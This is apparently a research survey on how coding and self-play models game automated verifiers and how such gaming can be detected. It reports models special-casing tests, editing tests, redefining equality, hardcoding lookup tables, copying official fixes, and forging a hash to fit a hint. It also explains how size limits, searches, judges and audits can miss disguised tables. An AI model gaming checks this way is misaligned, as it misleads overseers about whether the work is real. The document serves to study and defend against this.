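These figures cover several kinds of cheating, and only one, special-casing, resembles a lookup table. Special-casing means writing code that recognizes a particular test and returns the output needed to pass it. For example, GPT-4.1 wrote code that looked for `other_method`, a name that appeared in the test, and returned "different_string", the text the test required. The other kinds were editing the tests, redefining equality so that every comparison succeeded, and counting how often the tests had called a function in order to change its output accordingly.

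Zhong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 sort the successful cheats into these four kinds. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's models mostly used special-casing, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. If the OpenAI pattern holds for GPT-5 alone, GPT-5 special-cased a test in more than a third of those tasks. In a one-off task, a model can write a correct general program and add an exception for the altered test, so special-casing doesn't necessarily produce a complete lookup table.

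Replacing loose instructions with the strictest ones cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks from 92% to 1%, and o3's from over 85% to 33%. The strictest instructions told the models to stop at a faulty test and not to shape their code around the tests. Letting models withdraw from a task and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero.

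These rates are hard to apply to induction tasks. ImpossibleBench measures what models do when they can't pass honestly, so its rates are likely to be much higher than rates on the same tasks with correct tests. An induction task can also have no written instructions besides the proposer's message, with the examples showing what the program should do. A model that writes a program to store those examples has handled the other inputs badly, but it hasn't broken any instruction.

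### How often do current models hardcode answers?

Hardcoding seems less common on ordinary coding tasks, but few studies count it separately. In the *EvilGenie* experiments, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 stored answers or took a shortcut in 7 of the 70 contest programs that passed the visible tests. Developers' own figures are hard to compare. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.1 on a set of impossible tasks for its system card, but Zhong and colleagues note that the card has no explanation of how Anthropic built or scored them.

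The most recent independent rates are for cheating in general. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 successful attempts by coding models on five benchmarks. They counted a violation only with evidence that the model had knowingly used an illegitimate method and that the method affected, or was meant to affect, its grade. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks, they compared models on tasks that the models in each comparison had passed:

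| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Much of this was copying. The tasks came with the software project's history, which often contained the official repair, and many models looked it up. Most of the recent fall also came from less copying. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better behavior, because they didn't give every model the same access to project histories and the internet, and that could also explain it. GPT-6 Astra's 0% rate on these tasks is therefore weak evidence of whether it would store examples in an induction task.

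The audit treats hardcoded output as a separate category. In one case, the user had revealed the first six characters of the correct answer, a code that the model was supposed to derive from an image. The model made up a constant, hashed it, and submitted a result that began with the same six characters. If these were hexadecimal digits, an arbitrary constant would match them about once in 16.8 million tries. Luo and colleagues conclude that the model had adjusted its calculation to fit the clue. The code looked like a real computation, which shows how hard it can be to recognize a stored answer by reading a program.

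Less extreme cases are harder to classify. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes "visible-test overfitting", which includes code that checks for sample inputs or expected text from the tests. Its example is a change to Carbon, a library for handling dates, in which a model added a condition based on the settings in one visible test. The condition might be a sensible part of the program or an exception for that test, so a count of hardcoded programs would depend on how the person counting classified it.

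The lookup table used in place of a C compiler in *SpecBench* was a clear case of listing the examples instead of finding the rule, but Zhao and colleagues did not report how often models wrote such tables.

### The missing figure for Absolute Zero Reasoner

*Absolute Zero* does not report how many of its solver's induction answers were lookup tables. We can't estimate that number from the results for trains, because the held-out pairs in *Absolute Zero* should catch most plain tables and so discourage them during training.

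Some tables with a good default or a well-chosen label can still pass. How often they do depends on the tasks the model writes for itself, which change during training. A low rate at the start could rise later, as it did near step 250 in the experiment with trains, or tables could disappear because they usually fail.

The paper's benchmark scores also can't show whether trained models list the examples. The scores come from separate mathematics and coding problems, and a model could improve on those while some of its passing induction answers were lookup tables. To measure how often this happens, someone would have to save the passing programs from several points in training, run each on many new inputs, and read the programs that fail.

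## What other checks catch what held-out inputs miss?

A wrong program can pass every held-out input if its mistakes are rare or lie outside the range the tester sampled. Other checks use different evidence, such as the program's length, its source code, or a search aimed at that particular program. All of these checks miss some lookup tables, and most can reject a correct answer.

### Limits on size

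A lookup table grows with every example it stores, so a verifier can reject long programs or take points off for length. In the digit-replacement task, the rule adds up a fixed value for each digit and is 47 characters long. The program that stores five whole lists is 95 characters long, so a limit of 25 characters above the rule's length would reject it.

A penalty is gentler than a limit. If L is the answer's length and L_ref the reference program's, the reward for a passing program could be

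1 − β · max(0, L − L_ref − 25)

With β at 0.01, the stored lists would lose 0.23 and still score 0.77 if they passed. A genuine attempt that failed would score 0, so training can still favor a lookup table when the penalty is small.

The best evidence on size comes from logic puzzles. In *INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026), each problem describes several small "worlds" of up to 12 objects. The objects may have properties P and Q, and two kinds of arrow, R and S, connect them. Some objects are labelled, and the model must write one logical formula that picks out exactly those objects in every world.

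In one problem, the reference formula selects an object x if everything that x points to with an S arrow has its own S arrow to something with property Q. The formula has 15 nodes, counting each operator, property and variable as one. GPT-5.4 found the same formula. GPT-5.2 also fitted every world, but with a 70-node combination of conditions, such as x having no S arrow to itself. On a harder problem with another 15-node reference formula, GPT-5.2 needed 370 nodes.

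Batzoglou then took the formulas that fitted all the original worlds and tested them on five new worlds per problem, drawn from the same generator. The table shows the share of new worlds that these formulas matched exactly, for five of the models.

| Model | At most 1 node longer than the reference | More than 1 node longer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 97.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.6% | 24.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.7% | 15.9% |
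| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.8% | 20.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 84.6% | 73.3% |

The 73.3% figure comes from only about three formulas, because Gemini 3.1 rarely wrote long ones. The middle column includes exact copies of the reference formula, which match any new world by definition, and long formulas might be more common on hard problems. To account for both, Batzoglou left out exact copies and compared different models' formulas for the same problem. Compact formulas then matched 86.9% of the new worlds, and bloated ones matched 12.5%.

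A size limit also changes which model scores best. Without the limit, GPT-5.2 solved 43.7% of the 375 problems and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 34.4%. When formulas could be at most 25 nodes longer than the reference, GPT-5.2 fell to 19.5% and Gemini 3.5 Flash only to 33.9%.

Batzoglou reports a similar pattern for exception rules in *ABD*, a companion benchmark of 600 problems. Each problem gives a rule that normally holds, such as "anything with an R arrow to an object with P has Q", and worlds in which some objects break it. The model must write a formula that identifies the exceptions. *ABD* calls this task abduction, but the model is inferring a rule, not looking for an input as it would in an abduction task.

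Gemini 3.1's formulas covered every rule-breaking object on 98.0% of problems in the original worlds and 69.7% in the held-out worlds. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 85.2% to 24.8%, and its formulas averaged 66 nodes, compared with 12 for Gemini 3.1. On problems that several models had solved, formulas at most as long as the reference stayed valid on new worlds 85% of the time, while longer formulas did so 28% of the time.

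Part of that gap may come from how many exceptions each model's formulas allowed. A formula that declares every object an exception is short and always valid, so Batzoglou also counts exceptions. GPT-5.4's formulas averaged 0.42 more exceptions per original world than the minimum, and Gemini 3.1's averaged 1.30 more, so GPT-5.4's left less room for rule-breaking objects in new worlds. The original worlds were also harder than the held-out ones, because the generator had chosen them to defeat simple shortcuts, so the drop is not a clean measure of overfitting.

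A size limit that admits the correct rule also admits any shorter wrong rule, such as the first-digit program from the digit-replacement task. In one version of *INDUCTION*, some worlds have decoy labels that the formula must not match exactly. For a problem with an 18-node reference formula, GPT-5.2 answered "x has Q or an R arrow" and Grok 4 answered "x has P or an R arrow". Both formulas have 8 nodes and both passed, although they give different results for any object that has Q but neither P nor an R arrow. Even formulas close to the reference in length matched only 7% to 17% of new worlds in this version.

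A Python program can also get around a size limit by packing its lookup table into a string, which counts as a single node however long it is. Counting characters prevents this but penalizes comments and long variable names, so a verifier should count nodes and add the length of any stored constants. Measuring size takes almost no compute. The main drawback of a limit is that it rejects some correct answers for being long-winded; Grok 4's longer formulas, for example, still matched 41% of new worlds.

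*INDUCTION* and *ABD* measured the size of finished answers but did not train models with a size penalty. Training with one could encourage short wrong rules as well as right ones.

### Searching for a disagreement

A fixed set of held-out inputs is the same for every answer. A search can instead look for an input on which one particular answer differs from the reference program. Suppose that the task is to add up the even numbers in a list, and a model submits this:

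```python
def f(numbers):
    return sum(n for n in numbers if n in (0, 2, 4, 6, 8))
```

The program stores the even digits instead of testing whether a number is even. If every held-out list contains only single digits, the program passes no matter how many lists there are. A search that takes constants from the code and tries nearby values would soon reach 10 from the stored 8. On the list [10], the reference program returns 10 and this program returns 0.

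Fuzzing is a common form of this search. A fuzzer makes small random changes to inputs, runs the program on them, and keeps any input that reaches code no earlier input reached. It is good at finding special cases that have their own branch. The condition above has no separate branch for 10, so a fuzzer would find that fault only by trying larger numbers.

The reference program makes these checks easy to run, since it produces the correct output for any input the search tries. The checks mostly require computing time, because the search runs both programs many times for every answer.

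Counterexample-guided synthesis uses the same search to help a solver improve its program:

1. The solver writes a program that fits the known pairs.
2. The search looks for an input on which this program and the reference program differ.
3. If it finds one, the solver adds the input and its correct output to the known pairs and tries again.

Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues used this loop in the 2000s in Sketch, a system that fills in missing parts of programs. *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) builds a test for language models around it, using 1,114 Python functions from existing benchmarks. A model starts with ten input-output pairs and can request the hidden function's output for inputs of its choice, up to a limit of 30 pairs. It also has two chances to submit a program. Two testing tools, Pynguin and Mokav, search for an input on which the program and the hidden function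 give different outputs, and the model sees that input if they find one.

The best of the 18 models, o3-mini, succeeded on 52.7% of the functions, or 59.5% when it could see descriptive names such as `is_palindrome`. The newest of these models date from early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. On average, o3-mini used 1.6 of its two submissions when the names were hidden, so the search rejected its first program on more than half of the functions. Ordinary held-out inputs might also have caught many of those programs.

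A model that is shown each counterexample can add it to a lookup table. The patched table will usually fail the next search, because one more entry hardly reduces the number of inputs it gets wrong. But if a rule has only two or three exceptions, a model could patch them all in turn without identifying what they have in common.

A task builder can run the search for wrong rules before giving the task to any model. The *INDUCTION* generator keeps a pool of about 1,500 candidate rules and adds a new world only if it rules out at least one remaining rule. For *ABD*, Batzoglou also collected shortcuts from earlier models' answers, and the generator discards a problem if any shortcut on its list still works. In the digit-replacement task, a similar filter could have moved [1, 1, 1] into the shown pairs, because that input rules out the program that counts each different digit only once. These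 filters protect only against wrong rules that someone has listed.

A search can also find differences that don't matter. The reference program for digit replacement looks up each digit in a dictionary, so the list [−1] causes an error. The 47-character rule indexes a Python list, where −1 means the last item, so it returns 4. The two programs agree on every list of digits from 0 to 4, but a search that tried −1 would reject a correct answer. To avoid this, the builder has to state which inputs the task allows.

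No search can confirm in general that two programs always agree. For any program M that needs no input, we can write a program g that runs M for n steps and returns 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. The program g returns 0 for every n exactly when M never stops. A method that could always decide whether two programs agree could therefore decide whether M ever stops, by comparing g with a program that always returns 0. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide this for every program.

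Wei and colleagues accept this limit and count a program as correct if their tools find no difference. If two programs always finish but give different outputs for some input, trying every possible input in turn will eventually reveal the difference, but it may take impossibly long. If the range of inputs is small enough, a verifier can try them all. For lists of at most four digits from 0 to 4, that takes 781 runs of each program.

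### Changed inputs with a known effect

Sometimes a tester knows how a change to the input should affect the output, even without knowing the correct output itself. Software testers call a check of this kind a metamorphic test. In the digit-replacement task, joining two lists should add their outputs:

f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b)

The shown pairs include [4, 1] with output 7 and [2, 1, 0] with output 6, so the joined list [4, 1, 2, 1, 0] should give 7 + 6 = 13. Another possible test is to reverse a list, which should leave the output unchanged.

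| Program | Output for the joined list | Output for [1, 2, 3] reversed (should be 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program | 13 | 4 |
| Five stored lists, otherwise 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Each different digit counted once | 10 | 4 |
| Digit values plus a constant of 1 | 12 | 4 |
| First digit only | 7 | 7 |

Joining catches all four wrong programs, while reversal misses the two that ignore the order of the digits. But if the joining relation holds for all lists, the function must add up one value per digit, and the five shown pairs determine those values. A tester who knows such a strong relation has already done most of the induction. Weaker relations are easier to find but catch fewer wrong programs.

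A relation that sounds right can also be false. For example, doubling every number in the list doesn't always double the even-number function's output, since [3] gives 0 and [6] gives 6. Running the reference program on many inputs would expose this mistake, but it can't prove that a relation always holds.

A metamorphic test adds little when the tester has a reference program. If an answer breaks the joining relation, it must be wrong on a, on b or on the joined list, and comparing it with the reference program on those three inputs would reveal the error. The relation can still suggest useful inputs, such as lists with repeated digits. Metamorphic tests are most valuable when there is no reference program or running it takes a lot of compute. The renaming check on the train puzzles is also a metamorphic test, since new names should not change which way a train goes.

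### Reading the code

A verifier can also search the source code for stored examples. The simplest method is to compare every constant in the program with the shown inputs. This takes a fraction of a second and would find (1, 2, 3) and (3, 0, 2, 4) in the program that stores five lists.

This method misses the first-digit program, which contains none of the shown lists. The program does contain all five shown outputs, so a second pattern could match those. But small numbers are common in programs, and even the correct rule contains two of the shown outputs, 2 and 4. Encoding the lists as text or writing 7 as 3 + 4 can also hide stored values from a pattern search.

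Searching code for a simple pattern causes false alarms on legitimate tables. The five digit values in the correct program match the pattern for stored answers, and so do tax rates, irregular plurals and complete truth tables.

A language model acting as judge could recognize that digits recur in new lists and whole lists mostly don't. But a judge takes far more compute than a pattern search, and comments can mislead it. The comments in the matrix program that Zhao and colleagues print describe reconstructing a matrix from a list, but the program never reads the list's items. Removing comments and replacing variable names would help. If the judge affects the reward, training can also reinforce whatever the judge fails to recognize, a problem that grading by code was supposed to avoid.

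Even an accurate judge produces many false alarms if lookup tables are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 passing programs are lookup tables, and the judge flags 90% of them and 10% of the other programs. It flags 45 lookup tables and 95 legitimate programs, so about two thirds of its flags are wrong. Testing flagged programs further is therefore safer than relying on the flag alone. Most programs that only store answers fail quickly on fresh inputs, while a program that uses a table legitimately keeps passing.

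Some methods check the model's reasoning instead of its program. Moya and colleagues mention monitors that read the reasoning, and others that measure how much of it a model needs before its answer passes. A model that copies the examples might need very little reasoning, but so might one that spots an easy rule at once, which means this measure would also need a follow-up test.

### Auditing a sample

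When a check takes too many resources to run on every answer, a tester can run it on a sample of the passing answers and use the results to correct the training. Moya and colleagues work out when this reduces wrong answers without losing right ones.

The pass-or-fail record doesn't show which accepted answers are right, so an adjustment meant to reduce wrong answers could reduce right ones instead. No method based on the record alone is guaranteed to help, including the common precaution of keeping the trained model close to the original. A method that also uses other knowledge of the task, such as a reference program run on new inputs, can do better.

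An audit supplies that knowledge by revealing whether an accepted answer is really correct. The correction has to make accepted wrong answers less likely without slowing the rise in the overall pass rate. Let g be the direction in which ordinary training moves the model's parameters, and h the direction that most increases accepted wrong answers. Part of h points along g, and the correction leaves that part alone. It pushes against the remainder, h⊥, which is at right angles to g, with a strength λ. Accepted wrong answers become less common if

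λ‖h⊥‖² > h · g

The left-hand side is the rate at which the correction reduces them, and the right-hand side is the rate at which ordinary training would increase them. The pass rate still rises as fast as before, so correct answers must increase.

If a two-parameter model has g = (3, 0) and h = (1, 2), ordinary training raises the pass rate by 9 units, 3 from wrong answers and 6 from right ones. Since h⊥ = (0, 2), the condition for wrong answers to fall is 4λ > 3. With λ = 1, the pass rate still rises by 9, but wrong answers fall by 1 and right answers rise by 10. If h pointed along g, h⊥ would be zero and no value of λ would make wrong answers fall.

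The guarantee assumes that the audits cover every accepted wrong answer the model gives, that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, and that training moves in very small, exact steps. Partial audits can work if the wrong answers they find point in roughly the same direction as the rest.

Moya and colleagues tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, with another digit-replacement task. The model had to replace every digit in a sequence, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint that had the last two digits right but contained errors before them, so the model could pass by copying it. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and failures.

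| Training | Correct answers on test prompts |
|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 2.2% |
| With every accepted answer audited | 97.2% |
| With a quarter of accepted answers audited | 95.2% |

Without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, so nearly all of them were wrong. The result from auditing a quarter of the answers is encouraging, but the researchers had planted only one shortcut, so any audited example of it was informative about the rest. A model that wrote many different kinds of lookup table might need more audits. The audits were also free of mistakes, because the task has a known correct answer.

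Withdrawing the reward from wrong answers that an audit finds would be weaker than penalizing them. If the auditor checks a quarter of accepted answers, a lookup table keeps its reward of 1 three times out of four, for an average of 0.75. A penalty of −3 for each wrong answer found would bring that average to zero. If the auditor checks only 1%, the penalty has to be −99, and training then depends heavily on which few answers the auditor happens to pick. Moya and colleagues note the same difficulty with small audits, because their method gives each audited answer a weight that grows as audits become rarer.

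For an induction task, an audit could run a passing program on many fresh inputs. Using 459 inputs gives a 99% chance of catching a program that is wrong on 1% of inputs. Auditing a quarter of the passing programs this way adds an average of about 115 runs per passing program. An auditor who uses too few inputs, or draws them from too narrow a range, will label some wrong programs correct, and the correction won't discourage those programs.

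The following table sets each check against the four forms of lookup-table program.

| Check | Full enumeration | Enumeration with a default | Rule with patched exceptions | Enumeration disguised as a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size limit | Catches it if the stored examples take more space than the rule | Same as for full enumeration | Usually misses one or two patches | Often misses it, since it can be shorter than the rule |
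| Search for a disagreement | Catches it on almost any new input | Catches it unless the default is nearly always right | Catches it only if the search reaches an exception without a patch | Usually catches it with two inputs that share a label but need different outputs |
| Changed inputs | Catches it if the changed input isn't stored | Catches it unless the default happens to fit the relation | Often misses it if the rule itself obeys the relation | Misses it if neither the label nor the correct output changes |
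| Reading the code | Catches it easily unless the program encodes the examples | Same as for full enumeration | Finds the patches but may not show whether they are justified | Often misses it |
| Audit of a sample | Catches it in the sample with almost any fresh input | Catches it in the sample, but needs more inputs if the default is often right | Catches it in the sample only with many or well-chosen inputs | Usually catches it in the sample if the inputs are varied |

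## What changes when the same model writes the tasks and answers them?

Most of the checks described so far work best when someone other than the solver chooses the test inputs. In Absolute Zero Reasoner, a single model writes the tasks and answers them, so the held-out inputs meant to expose a lookup-table program come from the same model that might write one.

### One round of training

Zhao and colleagues repeat these steps throughout training:

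1. As proposer, the model reads six earlier tasks and writes a new program with one input, for a deduction or abduction task.
2. For an induction task, the proposer instead receives an existing program and writes ten inputs and a message about it.
3. The executor runs each program on its inputs, records the outputs, and discards tasks that break the rules.
4. As solver, the model answers the remaining tasks, and the verifier marks the answers.
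5. The rewards from both roles update the same parameters.

The executor guarantees only that the outputs follow from the program. All ten inputs of an induction task must run without error. The prompt calls for variety, but the validation step doesn't enforce it.

The proposer also influences which inputs the solver sees, because the solver gets the first half of the list. In the digit-replacement task, if the proposer had put the inputs with repeated digits first, the shown pairs would have ruled out more wrong programs, but the held-out pairs would have been a weaker test.

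### What the proposer's reward favours

The proposer earns most for tasks that the solver usually fails but sometimes passes. Training estimates this from eight attempts at each task. If s is the share that pass, the reward for a valid task is

- 1 − s, if some attempts pass and some fail
- 0, if all pass or all fail

Zhao and colleagues reason that a task teaches little if the solver always or never succeeds. But the success rate s includes passes the solver got by a shortcut.

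| Result of eight attempts | Proposer's reward | Reward if only genuine solutions counted |
|---|---|---|
| 8 shortcuts pass | 0 | 0 |
| 2 shortcuts pass, 6 attempts fail | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 genuine solution and 4 shortcuts pass, 3 attempts fail | 0.375 | 0.875 |

The proposer gets no reward for a task that a shortcut always solves, so the reward discourages tasks that anyone can pass with an empty list. But if the solver can't do a task properly and a shortcut only sometimes works, the reward encourages the task, because a few lucky passes make it look usefully hard. When the solver can sometimes do the task properly, shortcuts make it look easier than it is and lower the reward.

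If each attempt has an independent chance p of passing, the proposer's average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

The first term is the average share of failures. The second removes the cases where all eight attempts fail, which earn 0 instead of 1. The result peaks at 0.65 when p is about 26%.

Suppose a program scrambles a number with arithmetic too tangled for the solver to follow, then returns the remainder after division by 4. In the abduction version, a solver that guesses at random passes about a quarter of the time, so the proposer's average reward is about 0.65. If the program returned the whole scrambled number, every attempt would probably fail and the reward would be 0. A deduction version would have the same weakness, since the solver could guess one of four outputs. Lucky passes can therefore happen even when a task has only one acceptable answer, though they are more common when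 it has many.

The proposer benefits less easily from lookup-table programs. All eight attempts are tested on the same held-out inputs, so if they all store the shown pairs and use the same default, they pass or fail together and the reward is 0. The proposer gains only if some attempts pass and others fail, for example because two of them use a default that happens to be correct for the held-out inputs.

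These figures are calculated from the reward formula, not measured, so the size of the effect is unknown. The effect may also be self-limiting, because as the solver gets better at a shortcut, s rises and the proposer earns less for tasks that allow it. By then, however, the solver has already learned the shortcut, and tasks that earn no reward can still serve as examples for new proposals.

Changing where the reward peaks would change which shortcuts pay. Chae and colleagues tried a version that is highest when half the attempts pass:

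1 − 2|s − 0.5|

With one genuine solution and four shortcuts, the reward is 0.75, compared with 0.25 if only the genuine solution counted. The shortcuts would therefore raise the reward instead of lowering it. The new reward reduced final validation accuracy by 2%, but the experiment did not examine shortcuts, so they may have had nothing to do with the drop.

### Composite tasks that added nothing

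Proposing a task also involves passing an automatic check, and the model found an easy way to do it. Zhao and colleagues tried to make tasks gradually harder by having the proposer build new programs out of old ones. Half the time, they gave it one to three earlier programs and required the new program to use them all. A filter discarded any that didn't. The model often responded with the equivalent of this, where `g` is an earlier program:

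```python
def f(x):
    return g(x)
```

In symbols, f(g(x)) = g(x). The new program passes the filter because it uses the old one, but it is no harder to solve, so it is a degenerate answer to the proposer's own task.

The reward may partly explain this. A proposal that fails validation gets −1, and `g` has already passed, so a program that returns its result unchanged is very unlikely to fail. It can also get a high reward. If the solver passes tasks based on `g` in two of eight attempts, it will probably do about as well on the copy, which would again get about 0.75.

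Zhao and colleagues dropped composite tasks, which made no significant difference to performance. They suggest running both programs and penalizing the new one if it returns the same result as the old one. That would catch an exact copy, but a proposer could avoid the penalty by returning `g(x) + 1`.

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* cites Zhao and colleagues as reporting that the proposer tends to write trivial problems of the form f(x) = x. Their own account is narrower. They used the identity function as the seed program, and the collapse they describe happened in the composite experiment. In the main training run, their measures of program complexity and diversity rose, but those measures don't rule out shallow tasks. For example, the matrix program that never reads the items in its list is long and complicated.

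### Answers left in the program

Some proposed programs contained the answer. Zhao and colleagues found that variables defined outside the function sometimes gave it away. They print no example, but a simple case would be:

```python
test_input = [3, 4, 7, 2]

def f(numbers):
    return sum(n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 0)
```

If the required output is 6, a solver can copy `test_input` without reading the function. Zhao and colleagues wrote a procedure to remove such variables, but performance fell noticeably, so they kept them.

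They give two possible explanations. One is that the proposer was rewarded for a program it hadn't quite written, because the procedure changed the program after the proposer wrote it. The other is that the solver still reasons when it can see the answer, and learns from doing so. They compare this with STaR, an earlier training method in which a model sees the correct answer and writes reasoning that leads to it.

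The drop in performance is weak evidence that leaked answers help a model learn, because Zhao and colleagues describe it as a drop on the self-play tasks themselves. A solver that had been copying answers would score lower on those tasks once the answers were gone, whether or not it had learned anything from them.

The comparison with STaR is also incomplete. STaR removes the hint from the prompt before training the model on the reasoning, so the model learns to produce that reasoning without the hint. In Absolute Zero Reasoner the answer stays in the prompt, so a solver that copies it gets the same reward as one that works it out.

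The mismatch explanation is easier to accept, partly because some functions need the variables defined outside them, so deleting a table of values that a function uses would make a working program crash. A better test would be to train two models, one with the proposer told not to write variables outside functions and one without that rule, and compare them on tasks with no leaks.

Performance fell significantly when Zhao and colleagues removed comments and documentation from the programs. They suggest that comments are the proposer's only way to pass hints to the solver in these tasks, and that hints make some otherwise impossible tasks solvable. The reward would encourage partial hints. A comment that raises the solver's passes from none to two in eight raises the proposer's reward from 0 to 0.75, but a comment that lets the solver pass all eight times brings it back to 0.

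In induction tasks, the proposer can put the hints in the message. The only rule about the message's content is that it can't include the program's code, so the proposer could also list the held-out inputs and outputs. In the printed digit-replacement example, the proposer works out all ten outputs before writing its message, so it could include all ten pairs, and a solver could store them and pass. None of the printed messages lists the held-out pairs, and searching each message for the held-out inputs would catch the most obvious leaks.

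### Do loosely graded tasks still teach?

The best evidence that they do comes from an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues left out task types. They trained the 7-billion-parameter base model in several ways and averaged its scores on outside mathematics and coding benchmarks.

| Training | Overall average |
|---|---|
| None | 39.8 |
| Deduction only | 43.3 |
| Deduction and abduction | 43.8 |
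| All three types | 46.8 |
| All three types, without training the proposer | 45.4 |

Deduction, which has one right answer per task, accounts for half of the total gain. Adding abduction brought another 0.5 points, and adding induction brought 3.0. Any shortcuts the solver took on these tasks did not stop it from improving on problems it had not written.

The 0.5-point difference for abduction could easily be chance. The average includes two sets of 30 competition problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, each problem worth about 0.28 points, so two more correct answers would be enough to produce it. The gain from induction is harder to dismiss, but the paper reports no repeated runs to show how much the results vary.

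The experiment also can't show why induction helped. The model may have learned to infer rules, or it may have learned to turn a message into code, since some messages contain the rule itself. Zhao and colleagues did not train a model on induction alone, or on induction and deduction without abduction, so the benefit may depend on the combination of task types. They also don't say whether the runs with fewer task types had smaller batches. If they did, part of the gain could come from training on more tasks.

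The experiment also does not vary how strictly the verifier grades. To learn whether shortcuts held the model back, someone would have to train it on the same induction tasks with better held-out inputs. The 46.8 could come from mostly genuine solutions, or from a smaller number of genuine ones that outweighed many shortcuts.

Training the proposer added 1.4 points compared with only prompting it. If the reward led the proposer to write more tasks with unreliable shortcuts, the harm was smaller than the benefit of training.

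*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* also found induction to be the most useful type, using a different measure. The measure estimates how much a model can learn from a text by adding up how much its prediction of each piece improves from before it trains on that piece to after it has trained on everything. Induction tasks scored substantially higher than the other two types. During continued self-play, the scores fluctuated sharply instead of rising steadily, while the solver got worse and the proposed problems became repetitive. The paper cautions that not everything a model can learn from such text helps it complete tasks, and that the measure is new and not widely validated.

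### When proposer and solver share a mistake

When the same model writes the tasks and answers them, it can make the same mistake in both. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, planted such a mistake in Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, by training it to read "at most n" as "fewer than n". Asked how many prices in the list [4, 5, 9, 12] were at most 9, it counted two instead of three.

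The model then wrote task descriptions and programs to go with them. The solver saw only the description and an input, and had to predict the output. In all 1,302 tasks that Chauhan and colleagues audited, the model's own program gave the wrong count because it contained the same misreading. After three rounds of training on these answers, the model gave the right count on at most 3% of test samples.

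In other runs, a copy of the model without the planted mistake wrote a second program from each description, and that program's output became the answer key. The share of correct counts rose to between 23% and 58%. This is a best case because the copy was known to be free of the mistake. In practice, nobody knows in advance which models are free of a given mistake.

A correct key did not always lead training to correct a mistake. The training kept only tasks where between one and seven of eight attempts matched the key, much as Absolute Zero Reasoner rewards only tasks with mixed results. The model made another planted mistake on nearly every attempt, so almost no attempt matched the key, even though most keys were right. The filter therefore discarded the tasks that could have corrected the mistake. After six rounds in one run, the error rate had fallen only from 100% to 96%.

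The model's choice of inputs also caused a problem. In all but 4 of the 10,924 "at most" tasks it wrote, the list contained the limit itself. When the list contains the limit, a model can get the right count by including everything up to the nearest value at or above the limit. That rule fails on [4, 5, 12] with a limit of 9, because it also counts 12. As the model improved on lists that contained the limit, it overcounted more often on lists that didn't. After three rounds, it overcounted on 18% to 38% of the samples without the limit. Testing on more lists that contained the limit would not have caught the false rule.

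Chauhan and colleagues then asked the model for lists without the limit. It wrote none in 2,061 tasks they could check. Instead, it often put the request into the description, for example by adding that the limit did not count. A second program that follows such a description gives the same answer as the planted mistake, so an independent answer key doesn't help. The planting partly explains this, since the original model left the limit out in 27% of its tasks. But that model also moved the request into the description in many of the others.

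In these tasks the model predicted outputs, so the rates don't carry over to induction tasks, where it writes programs. In Absolute Zero Reasoner, the solver sees five correct input-output pairs along with the message, which can reveal that the message is wrong. But the held-out inputs also come from the proposer, and if all the pairs share an accidental feature, a similar false rule would pass.

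### Changing the filter, the evidence or the reward

Later systems still have a model write its own tasks but change what it controls. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) tests how much training depends on checking proposed tasks by running them. It compares seven combinations of rewards and filtering on deduction tasks in Python and in a small purpose-built language. Without the execution filter, training collapsed irreversibly whatever the rewards were. This is good evidence for keeping the filter, but deduction tasks have one right answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the filter is enough for tasks with many right answers.

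*Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) checks its solver's Rust programs with formal verification instead of sample inputs. Formal verification proves that a program meets a written specification on every allowed input, so a lookup table can't pass by happening to match a few held-out cases. The paper calls this training signal "non-exploitable", but a wrong program can still pass if the specification is incomplete. For example, a specification that requires only ordered output would accept the empty list that GenProg's repaired program returned.

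*Tempo-Zero* (2026) trains models to answer multiple-choice questions about videos. The proposer writes the question and the wrong options, but a fixed criterion determines the right answer. The solver must also cite the times of the events that support its choice, because a model can often guess the answer from a few frames. An abduction task could similarly ask for the program's intermediate values as well as an input, although a solver could get those values by tracing the program on a trivial input.

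*CompassPlay* (2026) keeps the tasks and the solver's training from Absolute Zero Reasoner but replaces the proposer's difficulty reward. The new reward depends on how closely a task's training update matches the direction of an update from correct solutions to 32 outside mathematics problems. A task that the solver passes only by luck might earn less under this reward if learning the shortcut moves the model in a different direction. However, the proposer still writes the held-out inputs, so the new reward changes which tasks it is rewarded for writing but not how well those inputs test an answer.

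## What would count as solving the task?

People who say that a model "solved" a task may mean any of four things:

- its answer passed the check
- its answer agrees with the reference program on every intended input
- its answer is the simplest account of the examples
- it reached the answer by the intended reasoning

Two answers to the digit-replacement task show how far these meanings differ. One is the program that stores the five shown lists and returns 7 for everything else. The other is the correct rule, found by a solver who assumes that the digits 0 to 4 stand for one another in some order and, without looking at the pairs, guesses the right one of the 120 possible orders.

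| Meaning of "solved" | Five stored lists, otherwise 7 | Correct rule, guessed | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the check | Yes if the check uses only the shown pairs, no if it uses all five held-out pairs | Yes | One run of the verifier |
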